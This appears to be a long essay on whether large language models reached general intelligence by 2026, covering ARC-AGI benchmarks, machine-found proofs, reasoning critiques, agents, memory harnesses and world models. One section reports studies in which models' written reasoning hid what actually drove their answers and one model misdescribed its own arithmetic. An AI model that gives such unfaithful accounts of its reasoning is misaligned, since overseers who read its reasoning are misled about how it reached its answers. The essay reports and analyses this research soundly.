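GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020. GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024, after four years in which companies greatly scaled up pretraining. That December a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could adapt to new tasks, accepted that o3 could. He did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find easy.

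Scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 started near zero and then rose just as fast:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | under 3 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 |

The December 2025 figure comes from ARC Prize, the March one from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, and the last two from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also gives GPT-6.2 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The price per puzzle has also fallen sharply. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper o3 setting cost about $20 a puzzle, which would put the expensive one at over $3,000. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports 89.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, slightly above o3's score, for 2 cents a puzzle.

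Pretraining also improved over these two years, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Comparing scores from the same model at different reasoning settings holds pretraining constant. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 46.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 when set to reason briefly, 56.0 per cent at a higher setting and 61.4 per cent at the maximum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored 13.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 without a chain of thought and 28.6 per cent with a long one. So reasoning helps with unfamiliar puzzles, though ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that the gains typically level off as models think for longer.

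Some of the rise comes from practice on ARC puzzles. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. A year later the foundation noticed Gemini 3 using ARC's standard colour for each number without being told that the numbers stood for colours, which suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. Such practice teaches a model what the rules tend to look like, but the model still has to work out the rule of each secret puzzle.

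### The proofs of 2026

Proof is a very pure form of multi-step reasoning, and AI systems became good at it faster than almost anyone had forecast. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, begins with OpenAI's announcement on 20 May that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

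A system described the same week has an unusually open design. According to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), George Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model propose proof strategies and checked each step in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify proofs line by line. Lean rejects a false step however convincing it sounds. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

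Companies have disclosed less about the bigger results. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September an internal OpenAI model settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. On 6 October the company released several hundred results together. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372, out of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given the model. (Williams gives 706.) OpenAI considered 63 per cent of the 372 fully solved, and 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ordinary use of ChatGPT Pro, far too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. But only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts,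 so outsiders can't see how the model found the other proofs.

Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. 观点新媒体's *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese press report, says the proof covers every dimension and also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. Mathematicians had worked on Kakeya for decades and had only recently settled it in three dimensions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company recruited experts to organise groups that would work out what the proofs mean.

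The best-documented and most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from a simple smooth estimate by much more than the square root of x. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but improved a long-standing bound on how many of the zeros are where the hypothesis places them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude.

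*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how the two divided the work. The work started from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To count points, Stepanov builds a function that vanishes many times over at each of them. A function of limited complexity can't vanish too often, so there can't be too many points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked in a toy version of the problem, and guided Claude to the right setting for the real one. Claude then proposed imitating repeated vanishing by applying a known construction, the theta lift, about √X times in a row to handle the primes up to X. Alpöge writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

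The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody has yet read as mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

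These proofs refute the idea that language models can only repeat arguments from their training data, but they are weaker evidence of generality. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports, citing Quanta Magazine, that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone. OpenAI's model solved about 9 per cent of the problems.

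Williams suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that a model might solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". The two views are compatible, because a program can check huge numbers of proofs, but nobody can test wedding plans that way. Whether reasoning makes a system general therefore depends on whether a model that learned to reason on tasks that are easy to check also reasons well on tasks that aren't.

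### Irrelevant details

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned whether models reason at all. For *GSM-Symbolic* they turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The models' scores varied from version to version and were usually lower than on the original problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy dropped by up to 65 per cent, and by 17.5 per cent for o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. The researchers concluded that models match patterns from their training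 data instead of reasoning logically.

The result for changed names and numbers is weak. Desi Ivanova and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that much of the reported variation was no larger than chance would produce on sets of 100 questions. Some of the new versions also had larger numbers, which make arithmetic harder.

The irrelevant sentences are better evidence, although the paper does not compare the models with people. Schoolchildren make the same mistake, since every number in a textbook problem usually matters. Later models also had this weakness. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues appended irrelevant remarks to maths problems, such as that cats sleep for most of their lives. This roughly tripled the error rate of DeepSeek's R1, though only from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent.

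The weaker claim, that distractions cause errors, still held for reasoning models in 2025, and a model that answers millions of questions a day will make such errors often. The stronger claim, that models only match patterns, is inconsistent with the proofs of 2026, because nobody had written down a proof of the local smoothing conjecture for a model to match.

### Long puzzles

Apple returned to the subject in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 20 need over a million.

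Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. Near the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had not reached their token limit. They did no better when the prompt contained the complete method for solving the puzzle. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that they reason, because following a known method requires no discovery.

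Critics replied within days. Alex Lawsen pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had included unsolvable versions of another puzzle, which involves ferrying pairs of people across a river, and had marked the models as failing them. These versions had six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, listing the moves for 13 discs would take more than 80,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When he asked the models to write a program that prints the moves, rather than list the moves themselves, they handled 15 discs.

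The limit doesn't explain all the failures, because models were already failing at eight to ten discs, where the list of moves fits easily. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the experiments the next month and confirmed that models struggled at around eight discs, but found that they could solve river puzzles with over 100 pairs when given solvable versions.

Ordinary slips probably account for much of the rest. If a model got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, and one wrong move spoiled the solution, it would solve 77 per cent of puzzles with 8 discs, 36 per cent with 10 and 2 per cent with 12. Its performance would seem to collapse even though it was equally good at every move. All-or-nothing scoring made some abilities seem to emerge suddenly in the same way.

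Elliot Meyerson and colleagues exploited this in November 2025. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and asked for only one move at a time. Several copies voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead. The system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows only that language models can carry out a method for any number of steps if something catches their mistakes, as Lean did in the Riemann proof.

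### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models, given hundreds of attempts, solve at least as many problems as their versions trained to reason. Training may therefore only make existing skills more reliable, in which case reasoning models are no more general than the base models they came from.

One reply is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. The AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so someone who guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful chains and found sound reasoning in most of them. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, the trained models stayed ahead however many attempts the base models had.

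Lifan Yuan and colleagues then looked for a new skill under controlled conditions. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions taught the model to combine more than two, which it could not do before. Training it on correct worked examples of the same problems didn't have this effect.

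The dispute also matters less for long problems than for short ones. If a base model gets each step of a 500-step argument right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the argument about once in 10²³ attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 61 per cent of the time. Even if this improvement is called sharpening, it makes practical a proof that the base model would almost never complete. Yue and colleagues' measurements may well be right for the small models and school-level problems they used, but their conclusion no longer looks tenable as a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

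### Whether training in one field helps in another

The most direct way to find out whether reasoning is a general ability is to train a model in one field and test it in others.

In July 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason about mathematics improves its other abilities. They first examined more than 20 open models that others had trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere, and some had got worse. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. When it learned by imitating worked solutions, it often lost ability in other areas. When it learned by reinforcement from the same kind of problems, it also improved at science questions, coding and planning, and kept its other skills. Imitation changed the model's internal workings far more than reinforcement did, including the parts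 it needed for ordinary conversation. The training method therefore affected how well gains in mathematics transferred to other areas.

Transfer also depends on the field being tested. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate model in each of six fields, then tested every model in all six. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved after training in other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables improved mainly when the model had trained on the same kind of task. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which covers mathematics, coding and science heavily. On this account, training in one field teaches habits such as checking an answer or trying another approach, and a model can apply them in another field only if it already has the relevant knowledge.

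A pretraining experiment by Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere is consistent with this. Compared with training on text alone, adding computer code improved their models' scores by up to 8.2 per cent on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2 per cent on general knowledge, while coding scores improved twelvefold.

All these experiments used fairly small models. ARC Prize's results offer a rough check on larger and newer ones. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (81.7 and 83.9 per cent) but very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games (2.55 and 72.44 per cent). The software around a model also affects its ARC-AGI-3 score. Still, a model that can work out hidden rules evidently isn't always good at exploring a game, even when the same foundation designed both tests.

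### How OpenAI's agents do at research

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents complete tasks for its own researchers without human help. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are useful here because they come from real work, and because all of it belongs to one profession. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them:

| Task | Period | Completed without help, per cent |
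|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to October | 79 |
| Writing code for running and serving models | August to October | 25 |
| Any task that takes a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23 |
| The same | October | 46 |
| Any task that takes a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13 |
| The same | October | 35 |

The gap between 79 and 25 per cent is surprising, since reinforcement learning trains models to write code. Monitoring mostly means reading charts and logs and recognising when something looks wrong. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to be correct and fast, fit into a large existing system and work on particular hardware, and a quick automatic test can miss most of these requirements. These differences would explain the gap, but OpenAI's figures don't establish that they do. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks of one kind than of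 the other.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they hand over since March, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. There is also no human baseline, and a new employee would presumably need help with many of these tasks too. Still, when asked to choose, the median researcher would rather give up 30 per cent of the team's compute than lose the agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI nevertheless considers humans "still central to AI development".

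An agent that can prove research-level theorems still fails at three-quarters of the tasks in an ordinary branch of programming. This suggests that reasoning alone does not make a system general and has to be combined with knowledge of the particular work, which the agents have in some areas and lack in others. The failures may not be permanent, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

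### What models do without writing anything

None of this shows that a general system has to reason in writing. In 2024 Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions to see where chains of thought help. They found large gains in mathematics and formal logic and very small ones almost everywhere else. On the broad exam MMLU, 95 per cent of the benefit came from items with an equals sign in the question or the answer.

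These models predate the spread of reinforcement learning, and questions that need little more than knowledge can't show what reasoning adds. But models have also become better at solving difficult problems without a chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5, when answering immediately, solved half of the mathematics problems that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes.

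Chess is a more extreme case. Deep Blue examined millions of positions a second. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 10 million games to predict a strong chess program's evaluations. It picks its moves without searching ahead, and reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Training can therefore compress a lot of reasoning into quick judgement. But the chess program had to search to produce the evaluations, and the network can play only chess.

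### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model's chain of thought may look like the reasoning behind its answer when it isn't. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models several example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models began to choose A, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. Their explanations gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

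Reasoning models are somewhat better than other models at disclosing what influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent.

Another group at Anthropic examined how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59 internally. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, a method taught in school that it had learned to explain but had not used.

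Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search program. They trained others on steps taken from unrelated mazes, which were useless as reasoning. These models did about as well, and sometimes better.

A maze solver that ignores its own steps must be finding the path within its layers, so the result can't apply to problems too hard for the layers alone, such as tracking five objects through a long list of swaps. In 2025, METR found evidence of this distinction when it repeated the experiment with hints, making some so complicated that the model could use them only by working through them in writing. When the model used one of these hints, its written reasoning nearly always revealed it. Written reasoning is thus a poor guide to how a model answers easy questions, but a much better guide to how it answers hard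 ones.

### Fast judgement in people

People also do a lot without conscious steps. In the 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions. In about four out of five, the commander recognised the kind of situation and acted without comparing options. In 2004, Bruce Burns compared chess players' results in normal games with their results in blitz, where they have less than 5 per cent of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the differences in skill.

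A neuron needs a few thousandths of a second to respond to another, so a judgement made in half a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Even a small language model can take more sequential steps than that in a single pass, though each of the brain's steps involves vast numbers of neurons at once.

But fast judgement depends on familiarity. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that a chess master could reproduce a position from a real game after looking at it for five seconds, but did hardly better than a beginner when the pieces were placed at random. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that people should trust it only in regular environments where the expert has had long practice with feedback. Kasparov could cope with changes to the rules of chess, as Legg and Hutter argued, but at first he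 would have to work out the consequences slowly.

A system with enough training could perhaps handle every familiar task by fast judgement. It might count as general over those tasks under Legg and Hutter's definition or Google DeepMind's levels, which measure only results. It would not count under Chollet's definition, which requires a system to cope with what neither it nor its developers could prepare for. To meet that requirement, a system needs some way to build new conclusions out of old ones. The steps don't have to be written down, since the Tiny Recursive Model works through them in numbers and Kasparov does so in his head.

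## What the three ingredients leave out

The leading models of 2026 are large, handle several modalities and reason, yet they still fail at jobs that ordinary adults learn to do. Either they need more of these three ingredients or general intelligence requires something else as well. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a test of ten abilities in 2025, and that test is a good place to start looking for an answer.

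### Where GPT-5 lost its points

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into narrower ones worth a few points each and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes 4 points for induction and 1 for adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback). A test of long-term memory storage might require a system to recall what it discussed with someone yesterday, or to format a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. The test has no fixed set of questions and people can mark it by hand, so two markers may arrive at different totals.

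| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 57, which is 43 points short of AGI. It lost 16 of those points on sight and sound, including the parts of working memory that use images or sound. It lost another 16 on long-term memory: all 10 for storage and 6 for retrieval, 4 of them for making things up. It also lost 7 on speed, 3 on reasoning and 1 on general knowledge. Perfect sight, hearing and reasoning would therefore have raised its score only to 76.

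These models score zero for storage because their parameters stop changing when training ends, so every conversation starts from the same ones. Developers compensate by giving the model a long context window (the text it can take into account at once) or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated knowledge. A rough calculation supports them. Someone who reads or hears 150 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in about 94,000 tokens daily, enough to fill a million-token window in 11 working days.

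Newer models would lose fewer points than GPT-5 in some areas. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent. GPT-5 also scored zero for adaptation, but models have since improved enormously at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which test a similar ability.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without memory

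GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By late July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features of the developer's own service. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces older parts with a summary, a process called compaction.

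OpenAI had already found that these features matter, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is only about 42 boards of 4,096 cells, even at one character per cell. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

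ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, per cent | Provider Adapter, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning helped greatly, presumably because the model could use it to reconstruct what it had forgotten. It also cut the cost from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at the maximum, since a model with a better plan needs fewer moves. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered, and each of the four runs cost less than $20,000. TNW notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when reasoning was set to "none". That run had no private reasoning to preserve, so the benefit probably came from a better record of the game.

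Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. Its score of 62.7 per cent may also be better than it looks. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, because the scoring heavily penalises detours. People are still far cheaper to run. ARC Prize calculates that a tester's brain uses 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a session of nine games.

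Which model is best at these games depends on the software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in November, but Faisal reports that it did so with the adapter and scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2. The gap is larger for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 per cent with the adapter and 49.8 with the standard harness. ARC Prize's results page, which does not specify the harness, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, below GPT-6.2.

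### Whether the harness is part of the system

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9 per cent score, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. TNW objects that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, and that the 99.9 came from an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports the settings and the cost. He concedes that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

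Chollet's line seems right for judging whether a system is general. Nobody would test a person by erasing their thoughts after every move, and the adapter contains nothing specific to the games. The standard score measures a narrower ability, which is how well a model plays without access to its earlier thoughts. TNW also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. Whether that result should count depends on how much knowledge of the games the designers built into the harness.

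However, memory can't replace a capable model. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games. Astra scored much higher on the semi-private games without either setting, even though Sol's own scores suggest that the public games are easier.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and they do not test learning over weeks or months, which several critics think is the main thing models lack. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

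### Continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that models can't learn on the job as people do. An employee becomes valuable over months by learning what colleagues want and noticing small mistakes, whereas a model doesn't improve after its first day. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every failure the teacher writes better instructions for the next student, but nobody can learn to play by reading instructions and trying once.

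The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but the same parameters store many different things, so a change that records a new fact can damage old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could previously answer. Ordinary training cut its score by 89 per cent, while their own method cut it by 11 per cent. Their method stores facts in a large table of memory slots and changes only the slots that the model uses unusually heavily for the new facts. Companies also have practical reasons to hesitate. A single set of parameters now serves millions of users, and a separate version for each customer would cost more to run and might need its own safety tests.

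At the end of 2025 Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, a model that compresses a long text by adjusting some of its own parameters as it reads. It predicted the continuation of texts of up to 128,000 tokens as well as an ordinary transformer did, and ran faster. But it was much worse at recalling exact details, a weakness similar to people's.

The most visible progress of 2026 came from improving the records a model keeps, without changing its parameters. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agent saves rules and reusable scripts in files that survive when its context window fills up, so it can keep skills as well as facts. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper awards by giving a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and letting it search that history with code. With a searchable history, the model doesn't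 have to guess in advance what will matter later, as it would when writing a summary, but it must know what to look for.

Patel had anticipated the use of summaries but expected them to be brittle outside programming. The 2026 results don't settle whether he was right, because the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game are short enough to write down. Written notes should work well for an accountant's rules about a client and badly for a saxophonist's sense of tone. Much office work lies between the two, and finding out how much of it notes can support would take tests lasting weeks.

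Some kind of memory seems to be a fourth ingredient. A larger model makes better use of its notes, but without notes, a model of any size retains nothing from a finished conversation. It is less clear that the memory has to be in the parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that continually adjusts the parameters, but nobody has shown that a good enough system of stored notes couldn't work as well.

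### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system that learns from human writing can't go far beyond what people already know. They think future agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, in one continuous stream of experience that lasts for years. Rewards would come from outcomes in the world, such as an exam result or a patient's heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer.

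Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated some 100 million more by trial and error. The proofs of 2026 also fit the argument, since in mathematics a program can check whether the system has succeeded.

Reasoning models already learn from experience in this sense. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts at problems and learned from which ones worked. But each attempt was short and unconnected to the others, and the learning ended before anyone used the model. Silver and Sutton's proposal adds a continuous stream of experience, which requires continual learning.

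Real-world experience is also slow to gather. A program can check 16 attempts at a proof in moments, but a company can't try 16 strategies on the same market, starting over each time, and it may wait years to learn whether one worked. An agent in that position needs to learn a lot from a single outcome, and that ability is the next candidate.

### Learning more from fewer examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a student who did well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought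 the problem could be solved, since people are proof that better learning is possible, but he declined to explain his ideas for solving it.

In January 2026 *ARC Prize 2025* similarly judged that the leading models could still reason only in areas their training had covered. Eight months later GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. The secret games used in the test differ from the public ones, so the model was generalising from very little experience, at least within a familiar type of puzzle.

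Astra's gains did not extend to every task. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index of intelligence, the same as the model it replaced, and got worse at some tasks, including banking support and scientific programming. If Astra had simply become better at generalising, its results should have improved more evenly. OpenAI's agents also succeed at some research tasks three times as often as at others.

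Models may now learn a new game quickly because they trained for so long, much as a grandmaster quickly picks up a chess variant. If so, Sutskever's complaint about how much training they need still stands. But "better generalisation" describes the gap without proposing a way to close it. A developer can try the other candidates, such as adding a memory to a system or changing what it predicts, and then check whether the system generalises better.

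### World models

LeCun proposes one such change. In his design, a world model predicts what the world will be like after a given action, so that a system can try out a plan internally before acting. He thinks that a system should learn this from video, and that predicting every pixel is a waste, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. It should predict a compressed description instead:

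$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert$$

Here x is the current image, a is an action and y is the image after the action. E is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and P predicts the new list from the old one and the action. E can learn to leave out whatever is unpredictable, such as the leaves. E could also make the error zero by giving every image the same list, so the training procedure has to prevent that.

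Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. It trained the model on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To have a robot arm move an object, the researchers gave the model a picture of the desired result. The model predicted the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements, chose the sequence whose outcome was closest to the picture, carried out the first movement and planned again. In two laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of attempts and a box in 65 per cent. These are good results for so little robot data, though the tasks are simple. LeCun left Meta later that year to found a company that builds world models.

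Language models seem to acquire at least simple world models without the kind of network LeCun proposes. In its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote down how each mechanism worked and used the rules to plan, which is what LeCun wants a world model for. But those games are small, and the same action always has the same effect. Soft, slippery or hidden objects are much harder to predict, and language models that control robots still fail at most household chores. A general system needs to predict what its actions will do, but it's doubtful that it needs LeCun's kind of network for work on a computer, and the question is still open for physical work.

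### Symbolic models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models who helped write the ten-ability test, also welcomed Astra's notes. He has argued for years that neural networks need to work with explicit symbols and rules, as algebra and computer programs do. A rule such as "pressing left turns the hub once" applies to every hub, including ones the system has never seen, while a network that has only learned from examples may fail on an unusual hub. ARC Prize reports that Astra described the games in logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. One note began "L8: hub q2", for the level and the position of a rotating part. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this use of rules and symbols "extraordinarily vindicating".

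Other results also show the value of symbols. Case and Danger combined their program, which contains no neural network, with the neural system that won the 2025 ARC Prize, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 competition leaderboard. The neural system alone had won with 24.03 per cent, though perhaps on different puzzles. Frieder's much stronger entry uses a language model to write a program for each puzzle, and a program is made entirely of symbols.

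This supports Marcus's view of what a general system does more than his view of how to build one. As far as outsiders know, Astra is a language model that learned to write symbolic descriptions during training and has no separate symbolic component. If so, symbolic models are a product of scale and reasoning rather than an addition to them. This could be wrong, since OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works, as Marcus himself notes. The software that models pass their symbols to, such as Lean or an ordinary programming language, is still a separate addition. It applies rules without mistakes, which language models still can't do reliably over thousands of steps.

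Marcus doubts that Astra's ability is robust and expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also wrote in September that, to his knowledge, no AI had done any of the ten tasks in a bet he made in 2024 with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. One task, translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks much closer after the Lean proofs of that autumn. For others, such as writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a computer can't check the result in this way.

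### Alignment

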